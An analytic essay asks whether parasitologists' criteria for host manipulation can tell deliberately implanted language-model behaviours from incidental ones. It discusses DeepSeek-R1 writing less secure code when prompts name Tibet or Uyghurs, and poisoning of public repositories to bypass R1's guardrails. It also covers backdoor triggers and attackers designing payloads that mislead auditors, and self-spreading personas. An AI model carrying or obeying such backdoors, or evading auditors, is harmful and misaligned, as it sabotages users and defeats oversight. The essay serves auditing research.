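# Can the criteria for parasite manipulation of hosts tell implanted AI behaviours from incidental ones?

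## The problem and the parasitologists' criteria

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn their behaviour from large amounts of text and from later rounds of correction and reward. Some of what they learn surprises the people who built them. A model's answers may reflect an odd belief, or it may write worse code for some customers than for others. An auditor who finds such a behaviour has to decide whether someone deliberately and secretly implanted it or it arose from ordinary training.

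Parasitologists have worked on a similar question since the 1970s. When an infected animal behaves strangely, is the parasite steering it, or is the animal just ill? In 1995 Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, set out four criteria for deciding. It is not obvious that these criteria apply to language models, but auditors need help because puzzling cases have begun to appear.

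One of them appears in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does) anyone can download. The testers gave it 50 coding tasks and varied the standing instruction before each one, for example by adding that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 variants, ran every combination five times and had a second language model grade the code for security. R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time with no such detail added, and 27.2% of the time when it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly worse, though none of these details had any bearing on the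 tasks. A human annotator checked 85 of the grades and put the grader's accuracy at 91%, so grading errors probably don't explain the gap, unless the names also affected the grader.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to tell why this happened. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow Chinese content rules, and that in the process the model had learned a negative association with certain names, which then affected the code it wrote.

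### How training works and where poison gets in

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, give the standard formula for the probability of a text of n tokens:

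p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining lowers the negative logarithm of this quantity over the whole training text, which means the model assigns that text an increasingly high probability.

All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

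Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) classify the opportunities for poisoning by who has access to the data. Much pretraining text comes from the public internet, where outsiders can plant material. They cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", although a few hundred documents have sometimes been enough. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes somebody inside the company, who may also know what the filters look for. However, some companies train on their users' ratings, which come from outside the company.

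People outside the original developer also fine-tune models. In slides for NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev lists open models as another route for poisoning. Someone with enough access doesn't need to tamper with the data. Banerjee and Aarne worry about swaps, in which an attacker replaces a model's weights with those of a doctored version trained elsewhere.

The kind of tampering researchers discuss most is the backdoor, a learned behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the input contains a particular feature (the trigger). A trigger can be a random string, an ordinary phrase, or a clue about where the model is running. R1's insecure code loosely resembles a backdoor, with "Tibet" as the trigger and the security flaw as the payload, but R1 also writes flawed code when the prompt doesn't mention Tibet.

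### Four origins

An odd behaviour can be a covert implant, meaning someone deliberately and secretly caused the model to learn it. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case, again involving DeepSeek-R1, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in DeepSeek's training data, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote, so the case deserves somewhat less weight than a controlled experiment.

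The behaviour may also be developer-intended, meaning that the model's own maker trained it in on purpose, whether or not it told anyone. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The model's visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but the answer was then a one-line refusal. The testers ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike noted that the refusals are consistent with the rules. It is fairly safe to infer that DeepSeek meant R1 to refuse.

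Other behaviours are side effects of intended training. In the best-documented example, OpenAI's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that a later model made the problem worse. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly eighty times as many per response as everywhere else. A habit picked up from the internet should have spread more evenly, so OpenAI examined its own training. The reward for the Nerdy style was meant to encourage playfulness, and nobody had intended it to favour goblins. But when OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, that reward scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

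Finally, the pattern may already have been in the training data without anyone intending it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that work with program code, describes natural backdoors: triggers that work on a model nobody tampered with, because harmless training data happened to tie some input feature to some output. It cites Tao and colleagues, who found such weaknesses in normally trained models by trigger inversion, a method that starts from a suspect output and searches for inputs that produce it. Zhang and colleagues found them in code models too. An auditor who finds a working trigger therefore has not shown that anybody planted it.

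Incidental behaviour, which nobody intended, consists of side effects and patterns in the data, but in practice the two overlap. OpenAI's reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that setting. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing the creature words. Earlier models can write the examples that later models learn from, and here a side effect of a reward in one model became a pattern in the data for its successor.

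If CrowdStrike's guess and Pliny's account are both right, R1 contains an implant, a refusal its developer intended and a side effect of whatever produced that refusal. So the auditor has to assess each behaviour separately.

### What depends on the answer

The most immediate reason to care is that knowing what caused a behaviour helps developers fix it. Once OpenAI knew that a reward had caused the habit, it removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and ended up with the habit too, so OpenAI had to suppress it with a written instruction in its coding product.

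Training a model on good examples without knowing why it misbehaves can make the problem look smaller than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such models can start misbehaving well outside programming, an effect called emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike also suspected in R1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on increasing numbers of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misbehaviour on the standard test fell steadily, but when the model had a standing instruction about coding, the misbehaviour persisted even after training on the largest set, about 43,000 examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Nobody intended the coding instruction to be a trigger, but an auditor examining the finished model would see something very like a backdoor.

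Real backdoors may be harder still to remove. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists as an open question whether a defender can train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. One idea is to train the model to respond to ten other passwords, then train those responses out and hope that the removal generalises to the unknown password.

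Blame depends on origin too, and people assign it quickly. VentureBeat wrote of the CrowdStrike result that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulation, although CrowdStrike itself had said that DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. A company that trained a model carelessly has done something very different from one that sabotaged its customers, even if the code is equally bad. If the behaviour was implanted, the point of entry narrows down the suspects. Almost anybody could have poisoned a public web page, but poison in private fine-tuning data suggests an insider or an intruder.

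Knowing a behaviour's origin also helps the auditor decide where to look next. After finding the goblin tic, OpenAI searched for related ones and found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons (most uses of "frog" were legitimate). This is a sensible way to follow up a side effect, because whatever rewarded mentions of one creature probably rewarded mentions of similar ones. An implant calls for a wider search, because whoever planted it may also have planted unrelated behaviours, and the access they used may still be open. Forethought recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, partly so that auditors can consult them later.

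Not every implant is an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues imagine Alice, who owns a dataset and suspects that Bob will train a model on it without permission. She adds texts to the dataset that cause any model trained on it to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. Later she gives Bob's model the prompt and counts how many tokens of her response appear among its top ℓ predictions at each step. If Bob never used her data, the chance that every token of the response y appears there is (ℓ/V)^|y|, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and |y| is the number in y. For the experiments' vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the top 20 predictions and a five-token response, that chance is about one in 10¹⁷. In tests on small models, they planted the secret response using less than 0.005% of the training tokens and detected it with a false-alarm probability below 10⁻⁵⁵. The models did no worse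 on standard benchmarks. Alice's mark counts as an implanted behaviour because it is covert and deliberate, but its purpose is to catch a suspected misuse of her data.

Her proof is strong because she chose the prompt and the response before she looked. An auditor who stumbles on a strange behaviour hasn't specified it in advance, and nearly any behaviour looks very improbable when described in enough detail. Searching the training data may not help either, even for an auditor who has it. Alice's secret, for example, never appears in the training text. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer in which a language model, given an exact description of the poisoning method and its effect, still failed to identify the poisoned examples. It would therefore be valuable to infer a behaviour's origin, even partly, from the behaviour itself.

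### Changed behaviour in infected animals

Host manipulation is a change in a host, caused by a parasite, that benefits the parasite. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* gives three popular examples. Hairworms drive grasshoppers into the water where the worms reproduce. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* attracts mice to the smell of cats, and it completes its life cycle inside cats. A nematode worm makes ants look like berries, perched where birds will see and eat them.

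Manipulation is one of three standard explanations for odd behaviour in an infected animal. The host may instead be defending itself, for instance by running a fever or by eating more to make up for what the parasite takes. Or the change may be a by-product, a consequence of infection that evolution never selected for its effect. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* calls this the "boring by-product" hypothesis, and also warns against assuming that an infected animal's behaviour is a host adaptation. A change can also benefit both host and parasite, which makes the explanations even harder to tell apart.

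Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, built a mathematical model of a young fish with a parasite that only drains energy, at a rate between zero and three quarters of the fish's standard metabolic rate. For each state of the fish and each level of food, they computed the hormone levels that gave it the best chance of surviving to adulthood. Infected fish did best with more of the hormones that govern appetite, growth and metabolism. They foraged more, grew faster and took more risks, and predators ate more of them. Biologists often read that set of changes as a sign of manipulation. Several of the changes also raised the parasite's fitness, even though the parasite could influence the fish only by taking its energy.

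This is called passive manipulation, meaning that the host's own response to infection happens to benefit the parasite. A simulation cannot measure how often this occurs in real fish, but it does show that a parasite can gain from a change in behaviour without having imposed it. Physiological studies have not yet resolved the difficulty. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, complain that most studies of mechanism never connect the parasite to the bodily changes they report, so researchers cannot separate what the parasite imposes from the side effects of being ill.

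Parasitologists were slow to take the rival explanations seriously. Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, dates the wave of enthusiasm for manipulation to a 1972 paper by Holmes and Bethel, and says criticism grew in the late 1980s and early 1990s, ending with the 1995 review. Poulin then looked for a trend in published results, using 137 comparisons of infected and uninfected animals. Each effect size was the difference between the two groups' average behaviour divided by the spread within them. Reported effects shrank over the years, with a rank correlation of −0.32 between effect size and publication date. Nearly all of the decline came from the 107 comparisons in which a predator has to eat the host for the parasite to move on, so manipulation would benefit the parasite. The other 30 showed no significant trend.

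One innocent explanation is that early researchers worked mostly on thorny-headed worms, whose effects on their hosts are unusually strong, and later researchers moved on to parasites with subtler effects. Poulin also thought it possible that authors and journals had held back weak results while the idea was in fashion. Under either explanation, the early examples were a poor guide to the typical case.

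### Poulin's four criteria

The 1995 review complained that biologists were calling changes in host behaviour "adaptations" on intuition. An adaptation, in this sense, is a trait that natural selection favoured because of what it does. Poulin proposed these conditions for using the word:

1. The change must be complex.
2. It must show signs of purposive design.
3. It is more likely to be an adaptation if it has arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites.
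4. Someone must have shown that it increases the fitness of either the host or the parasite.

Complexity matters because illness can easily make an animal slower or more restless but is much less likely to produce several coordinated changes at once. Purposive design is the fit between a change and its supposed function. The berry-like ant meets this criterion well because its appearance and location both help a bird find it.

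Specificity, which often comes up in discussions of backdoors, falls under purposive design rather than having its own entry on the list, because it is one way a change can fit its function. A parasite that needs to get into a bird gains little if its host becomes easy prey for every predator. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, mention research into how parasites avoid making their hosts easier for the wrong predators to catch.

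Requiring independent origins avoids counting one evolutionary event many times. Ten related worms that alter their hosts in the same way may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor, but if unrelated worms evolved it separately, selection is a better explanation than accident. Fitness means success in leaving descendants. For a parasite that has to be eaten, researchers usually demonstrate a fitness benefit with a predation test, in which they offer infected and uninfected hosts to the right predator and see whether it takes more of the infected ones.

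Independent origin only makes adaptation more likely, while the other three criteria are requirements for the change itself or for the evidence about it. The fitness criterion accepts a gain to either the host or the parasite, so a good host defence could pass all four. The criteria were designed to separate adaptations from by-products, and telling manipulation from defence also requires asking who gains. The same problem would arise for language models, because a behaviour with every mark of design could still be the developer's own.

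Poulin, who later revised the list, also checked the published examples against it. Some of the changes in host behaviour were very complex and very well suited to their presumed function, but most were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did before infection. There was some evidence that distantly related groups had converged on similar changes, but too little to settle much. For most of the known changes, nobody had shown a fitness gain to the parasite or the host, and few examples met more than two of the four criteria.

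A case can fail to meet the fitness criterion because the parasite gains nothing or because nobody has checked. The second reason is common, so we can't conclude that most supposed manipulation is really illness. Twenty years after the review, Poulin and Maure counted 138 pairings of a host with a parasitic worm that spreads by being eaten, all of them studied for manipulation. Only 26 had been tested for predation. For the great majority, Poulin and Maure wrote, researchers were still assuming the benefit.

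The simple increases in the survey are the closest match to the AI cases. R1 already wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, and the political names raised that rate. ChatGPT already said "goblin" occasionally before it began saying it far too often. In both cases the model did more of something it already did, so an auditor has very little complexity or design to judge.

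## What changes when the manipulator is a person

Poulin's criteria rest on an old form of argument. A behaviour suits some function well, accidents rarely produce such a good fit, and natural selection regularly does, so the behaviour is probably an adaptation. An auditor who decides that a behaviour must be an implant because it looks designed is using the same argument, with a person in place of natural selection.

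| Step | Infected animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The changed behaviour suits a function, such as getting the parasite into a bird. | The odd behaviour suits a purpose, such as weakening somebody's software. |
| Chance | Accidents of illness rarely suit a function this well. | Accidents of training rarely suit a purpose this well. |
| Source | Natural selection regularly produces such fit. | People who tamper with models can produce such fit. |
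| No other source | Nothing else does. | Nothing else does. |
| Conclusion | The behaviour is an adaptation. | Somebody implanted the behaviour. |

Biologists can fairly safely assume that only selection reliably builds traits suited to a function, because they know of no other process that does. The main doubt is therefore whether selection worked on the parasite's genes or the host's. In the AI version of the argument, the equivalent assumption is the weakest step, although the other steps have problems too.

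### Whose purpose?

A parasitologist judges fit against a standard that exists before the host's behaviour is studied. Fitness means the same thing for every parasite, and biologists usually know from other work which animal a worm has to reach next. For example, they can know that an ant's worm must get into a bird before they watch how the infected ant behaves.

Attackers have no common goal of this kind. They may want money, political influence, revenge or amusement. Bouaziz and colleagues imagine a dataset owner, Alice, who wants only for a model to give a secret response that she will recognise later. An auditor looking for harm would conclude that the response had no purpose, even though it did exactly what Alice wanted.

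The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a similar problem about the argument from design, which infers a creator from the intricacy of living things. In Sober's account, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. But nobody can say how probable the human eye is if a designer made it without knowing what the designer wanted and was able to make. The evidence for those aims and abilities must also be independent of the eye. Otherwise anyone can assume a designer who wanted exactly this eye, and the observation would favour design whatever the eye was like.

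For an auditor the problem takes a simple mathematical form. If B is the behaviour and g stands for each aim that an attacker might have, then

Pr(B | implant) = Σ_g Pr(B | implant, g) · Pr(g | implant)

The first factor is the chance that an attacker with aim g would produce this behaviour, and the second is the share of attackers who have that aim. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. An attacker who wanted to break into Tibetan institutions might produce that behaviour, though probably with a larger effect than CrowdStrike measured. Someone who wanted to embarrass DeepSeek might produce it too, but someone trying to steal cryptocurrency almost certainly wouldn't. An auditor who sees the behaviour and then puts all the weight on the aim that fits it best will get a high number for nearly any behaviour, so the weights have to come from other evidence,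 such as the record of past attacks.

Critics have replied that Sober's demand is too strict, because it would forbid everyday reasoning that is plainly sound. An archaeologist can recognise a worked stone as a tool without any idea of what it was for. That seems right, but the archaeologist knows a good deal about human hands and about what unworked stones look like. Auditors also know that their suspects are human, so they are much better placed than the theologian. But they don't have a good idea of which odd behaviours ordinary training produces by itself, which is the equivalent of knowing what unworked stones look like.

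### Fit without a manipulator

An accidental change rarely suits a purpose if it is random, but the changes that illness causes in an animal are not random. In *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts*, Heil (2016) asks whether coughing serves sick people by clearing their airways or serves the germs by spreading them. The same question arises for mosquitoes with malaria. Early in the infection, when the parasites cannot yet infect people, the mosquitoes are less attracted to humans than healthy mosquitoes are. Once the parasites are infectious, the mosquitoes become more attracted to humans and tend to bite more people per night. Their smell receptors change in step with this behaviour.

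The timing of these changes suits the malaria parasite very well, but researchers saw the same changes in behaviour and in the receptors when they treated mosquitoes with heat-killed *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Dead bacteria gain nothing from a mosquito's bites. Heil concludes that the mosquito's own genes probably control the change, through a shift in how the insect allocates its resources. The experiment doesn't rule out that the malaria parasite may have evolved to set off this response at a convenient moment, but it does show that a behaviour that suits a parasite can occur without one.

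Auditors who test many possibilities can also mistake accidents for meaningful effects. CrowdStrike tried 121 variants of the standing instruction. Even if none had any effect, an auditor who compared each with the baseline at the usual 5% threshold would expect about six to appear significant. Those six would be scattered among unrelated subjects, so a cluster of politically sensitive names is harder to attribute to chance. But a less careful auditor could easily pick the most sinister of the six and explain why somebody would have wanted it.

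People can clearly produce such fit, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows. The researchers fine-tune a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they add a short meaningless phrase at the start and change the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. They measure the attack success rate (the share of prompts containing the phrase on which the model follows the user's mistake) and the clean accuracy (the share of ordinary prompts it answers correctly). A working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models. An auditor testing the model could find the phrase only by guessing it.

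Training fits a model's behaviour closely to the training signal, including parts of the signal that nobody thought about. This undermines the remaining assumption, that only a deliberate, covert act would produce such a close fit. For example, the goblin references in OpenAI's models fitted a reward for playfulness that happened to score creature words highly.

Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) observes that when something is very good at achieving an outcome, it may be acting on predictions about how to achieve it, or some process may have selected its behaviour for achieving it. Often both are true. An implanted behaviour suits its purpose mostly because of prediction, since the attacker worked out in advance which data would have the desired effect. Ordinary training selects whatever behaviour scores well, so nobody has to foresee what that will be. Both routes can lead to the same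 behaviour. For example, a model that agrees with users' mistakes may have learned to do so from poisoned examples, or from ratings by users who like to hear that they are right.

Developers also shape a model's behaviour deliberately. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. It recommends adding positive AI archetypes to the training data so that the Assistant turns out well. A poisoner also changes a model's behaviour by adding chosen material to its training data, but here the developer does it. The resulting behaviour would be deliberate and well suited to a purpose, yet an auditor would be wrong to call it an implant.

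A weaker version of the argument survives. The auditor can ask whether this model's ordinary training would have favoured the behaviour, rather than whether only an implant could produce such fit. Ordinary training is a less likely source of the backdoor triggered by a meaningless phrase, because it is hard to think of an ordinary reward that would make a model wrong after those words and right everywhere else, though natural backdoors do exist. It is a more plausible source of R1's worse code for Tibet, since CrowdStrike could sketch how training on Chinese content rules might lead to it. To answer the question, an auditor has to know what the training rewarded, and outside auditors seldom do. Even a well-informed auditor has little to calibrate against, because it is unclear how often ordinary training happens to produce a behaviour that would suit an outsider.

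### Poulin's second thoughts

In 2010 Poulin returned to the 1995 criteria and judged them too strict. A simple change in behaviour can get a worm into the right predator as effectively as a complicated one, and selection will favour it equally. On the revised view, the main criterion is whether the change raises the parasite's fitness. Poulin also conceded that no straightforward experiment can distinguish a by-product that happens to benefit the parasite from a change that selection favoured for that benefit.

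The Pacific coral *Porites compressa* is host to the larvae of a trematode, a parasitic flatworm that has to get from the coral into a coral-eating fish. Infected polyps (the small individual animals that make up a coral) swell and turn pink, and the fish eat them. The pink colour looks very much like a signal produced by the worm to attract the fish.

However, the coral makes the pigment. In *Red fluorescent protein responsible for pigmentation in Trematode-infected Porites compressa tissues*, Palmer, Roth and Gates (2009) shone blue light on the coral and found that healthy tissue glowed green and infected tissue red. They separated the components of the pigmented tissue and traced the red to a protein found only in the coral's outer layer. Damaged corals often take on unusual colours, possibly as a kind of inflammation, and Palmer and colleagues inferred from where the red protein appears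 that it plays a part in the immune response. This is likely but not certain, because they did not test whether the protein fights the worm.

Suppose the pink colour is part of the coral's own defence and the worm benefits from it. Experiments on living corals and worms still can't show whether selection ever favoured worms that provoked more pink than others, because they measure only what the pigment does now. Fish will take the pink polyps in a predation test, and healthy corals will turn pink when infected in the laboratory, whether or not that selection happened.

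Biologists can accept this because once a by-product of infection helps a parasite, any inherited variation that strengthens the effect will tend to spread. *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* (2025) cites growing evidence that such by-products may be precursors of adaptive manipulation. A chance benefit may therefore be an early stage of manipulation, and exactly when it became an adaptation matters less than whether the benefit is real. Poulin and Maure call improved transmission under realistic conditions the "acid test" of adaptive manipulation. *Wolbachia-Driven Memory Loss in a Parasitic Wasp Increases Superparasitism* (2022), a study of a bacterium that infects wasps, reviews Poulin's criteria and describes the parasite's fitness as clearly the most important. Its version of that criterion counts only benefits to the parasite, whereas the 1995 version accepted a benefit to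 either the host or the parasite.

Others are stricter, and Poulin has taken both positions. Herbison and colleagues, including Poulin, wrote in 2018 that researchers need evidence ruling out the alternatives before they can confirm adaptive manipulation, and that without it the field will keep relying too heavily on convincing narratives.

The revision makes the criteria less useful to an auditor, because it keeps the benefit criterion, which an accidental behaviour can meet, and drops the ones that might have shown the behaviour was accidental. If R1 writes weaker code for Tibetan organisations, anyone who wants to break into their systems benefits, whether or not anybody arranged it. A biologist could reasonably call the equivalent case manipulation without investigating further, but an auditor has to decide whether to accuse somebody and must first rule out an accidental benefit.

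### A question about history

Whether somebody intended a behaviour is a fact about the past. If two companies ended up with identical models, weight for weight, one because an attacker poisoned its data and the other by chance in ordinary training, every test an auditor could run would give the same result on both. The same behaviour would be implanted in one model and incidental in the other, and only evidence from outside the models could show which was which. In practice two training runs never coincide like this, and an attacker's methods may leave traces in the weights. But such traces are useful because they are evidence of what happened during training.

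Security researchers often include the origin of a behaviour in their definitions. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) defines backdoors as malicious modifications of a network that give an attacker some control over its output, and data poisoning as an attacker's addition of malicious data to a training set. These definitions work well in a laboratory, where the researchers are the attackers and know what they did. An auditor who finds a trigger in somebody else's model can't apply them, because the auditor doesn't yet know whether there was an attacker. A looser definition that leaves out the attacker lets the auditor describe the finding before explaining it.

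Biologists' standard way of separating such questions comes from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. In 1963 he proposed that asking why an animal does something can mean asking about the behaviour's bodily mechanism, its development during the animal's life, its present function or its evolutionary history. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) cautions that a behaviour's original function may differ from its current one. Parasitologists have since discussed Poulin's criteria within Tinbergen's scheme. *Microorganisms Associated with Mosquito Oviposition Sites* (2021), a review of the microbes found where mosquitoes lay their eggs, draws on both Poulin and Tinbergen for the questions researchers should ask before treating a microbe's influence on mosquitoes as a product of evolution: how the interaction affects each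 side's fitness, how it works, how it develops within a lifetime and how it evolved.

Most research so far has focused on mechanism. The mosquito review reports this for its own subject, and *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (2021) reports it for the parasite that draws rodents to cats. Researchers have learned a lot about the hormonal and neural changes in infected rodents, though they have not identified the parasite genes responsible, and they have barely explored how the change develops, whether it is adaptive or how it originated. They can therefore understand much of how a behaviour is produced while knowing almost nothing about why it exists. The wasp study *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026) also cautions that "benefit is not mechanism", so evidence that a behaviour helps the parasite does not establish how the behaviour is produced.

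*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows methods from neuroscience to study AI models, restates Tinbergen's questions for machines, following earlier work by Rahwan and colleagues. The development question becomes how engineering methods, including the choice of training data, gave the machine its behaviours. The mechanism question stays much the same. The evolution question becomes which incentives shaped the dominant models. The function question becomes, roughly, what purpose the machine serves or what consequence it brings. Auditors investigating a possible implant should ask about purpose and consequence separately. If a model writes insecure code for Tibetan users, that behaviour has a consequence whatever its origin, but it has a purpose only if somebody wanted it.

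The scheme also reveals an advantage of investigating models rather than animals. Whether a change in an animal is an adaptation depends on evolutionary history, which spans thousands of generations that nobody observed. Whether somebody implanted a behaviour in a model depends mostly on the model's development, which happened recently on computers that can keep records. A company that saved its training data and intermediate versions of the model has a nearly complete record of that development, though it may still fail to recognise poisoned data when it examines it, as happened with Phantom Transfer.

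### Where the comparison breaks down

No published work appears to apply Poulin's criteria to backdoors, so there is no agreed mapping between the two. The natural choice is to treat the model as the host, the attacker as the parasite, the poisoned data as the parasite's genes and the attacker's gain as fitness. Biologists call a change in an animal a host adaptation when it serves the animal's own interests, in the sense that selection favours whatever helps it breed. A model leaves no offspring, and it is far from clear that it has interests, so the nearest equivalent is a behaviour that serves the developer.

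The analogy between genes and poisoned data fails first. Genes for a manipulation become more common when it succeeds, but a poisoned document that has its intended effect produces no further copies unless the attacker decides to write some. A parasite's fit to its host therefore reflects success over many generations, while an implant's fit reflects only what one attacker expected to work.

This matters most for the fitness criterion, the one Poulin kept. Suppose an attacker gives a model a secret trigger and the company withdraws the model before anybody uses it. The attacker gains nothing, but the behaviour was still an implant. In biology, a change that never benefited any parasite cannot be a parasite adaptation. An AI behaviour can also benefit someone who never intended it, so an auditor learns less from measuring the gain than a biologist does.

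An attacker may also tamper with only one model, once. Investigators then have a single case to study and no independent origins to count, whereas a biologist can collect hundreds of infected snails and compare several related worms.

Perhaps the most awkward difference is that an attacker can think about the auditor. Concealment evolves in nature too, but only against animals that affected the survival of the concealer's ancestors, so worms have not evolved to fool parasitologists. A person can read the literature on auditing and choose a payload that looks like a common fault. An auditor who came across the model that agreed with users' mistakes, for example, might well put its behaviour down to ordinary flattery. An attacker can also plant a behaviour that seems to serve a rival, so that the rival gets the blame. A crude or familiar fault is therefore weaker evidence of an incidental cause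 than a crude change in a sick animal would be. An obvious benefit to someone is also weaker evidence that they implanted the behaviour.

On the other hand, people sometimes say what they did, which parasites cannot do. Pliny the Liberator, for example, helped to write an account of the DeepSeek poisoning. Attackers also send messages, pay for servers and leave their names in access logs.

### Fit with no designer at all

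So far, the possible sources of a well-fitted behaviour have been people and training. Raymond Douglas explores another in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about "Spiral Personas", mystical AI characters that turned up in many users' conversations and seemed to spread from one user or model to the next. Adele Lopez had already described them as parasitic, and Douglas asks what parasitology would predict if that were literally true.

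Selection requires something that gets copied. Douglas argues that this is a pattern of information that can persist in both models and people, rather like a virus, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona's apparent intentions are therefore a poor guide to what the pattern does. A persona could be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads, because the friendliness might help the pattern spread.

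Douglas describes several routes of transmission and expects each to favour different traits. A persona that depends on one user coming back for months should do relatively little harm, for the same reason that a parasite passed on by close contact does badly if it kills its host too soon. A persona that gets users to recruit others on Reddit or Discord can do more harm and still spread. The route that matters most for auditors runs through training data. Users post a persona's writings online, developers collect the text, and a later model learns from it. The user needs to stay well only long enough to upload the material, so the persona can do the most harm by this route and still spread. This can happen without anyone, including the persona, intending it.

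An auditor might apply Poulin's list to a new model that urges its users to publish its writings. The behaviour suits a function, since it spreads the pattern, and the pattern gains from it. Douglas predicts that personas will converge on traits that help transmission, such as seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and spreading "seeds" of text, so similar behaviour may turn up in other models. Even the material in the training data would look like poison, though nobody would have planted it. The behaviour would count as incidental because nobody intended it.

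It is doubtful that this has happened. Commenters on Douglas's post argued that training pressure explains Spiral Personas without any parasite. Vaguely spiritual text is plentiful in training data and some users find it very engaging, so a model rewarded for engagement or approval would learn to produce it and to steer suitable conversations towards it. One of them pointed out that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once OpenAI's GPT-4o was gone, whereas a pattern that could jump between models should have kept appearing in others. Another objected that models do not evolve in Darwin's sense, because training shapes their weights directly and copying the weights introduces no errors for selection to work on. On this view, all their traits are by-products.

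Douglas has partial answers. The post lists the rapid replacement of models as a difference from biology that might drive lineages to extinction, so the end of GPT-4o is not decisive evidence against its argument, although it is hard to reconcile with the claim that personas already spread between models. As for Darwin, Douglas compares the process to the evolution of culture. People kept the cooking methods that worked without knowing why they worked, and most of the improvement came from that filtering rather than from foresight.

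The post also predicted that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within a year or so, each adapted to its own route. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that counts against the idea. If the commenter is right about GPT-4o, there has been little left to diversify. Three parasitologists read the post and found it broadly sensible as parasitology, but their opinion doesn't settle much about the models.

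Training pressure is the simpler explanation and probably accounts for most of what users saw. Still, Douglas's training-data route requires only a few conditions, and the goblin case met most of them, since one model's verbal habit turned up in the training data for a later one. AI therefore has something like generations, because text from one model can shape the next. Whatever makes some of that text more likely to be kept and reused acts as a kind of selection, even if nobody is aware of it.

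Selection and design may become harder to tell apart. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) describes a persona, taken from the same online communities, that directed its own copying onto other models. If such a persona ever spread outside an experiment, its traits might come partly from selection, partly from the people who passed it on and partly from its own planning. An auditor could not then say clearly whether anyone had intended them.

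## Complexity as a sign of design

Complexity came first on Poulin's 1995 list because coordinated changes are unlikely to be a by-product of illness. Similarly, coordinated behaviours in an AI may be unlikely to be a by-product of careless training. Coordination matters more than the number of changes. A sick animal may eat, move and breed less, but all three changes follow from being ill, and none depends on the others for its effect.

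### An ant that looks like a berry

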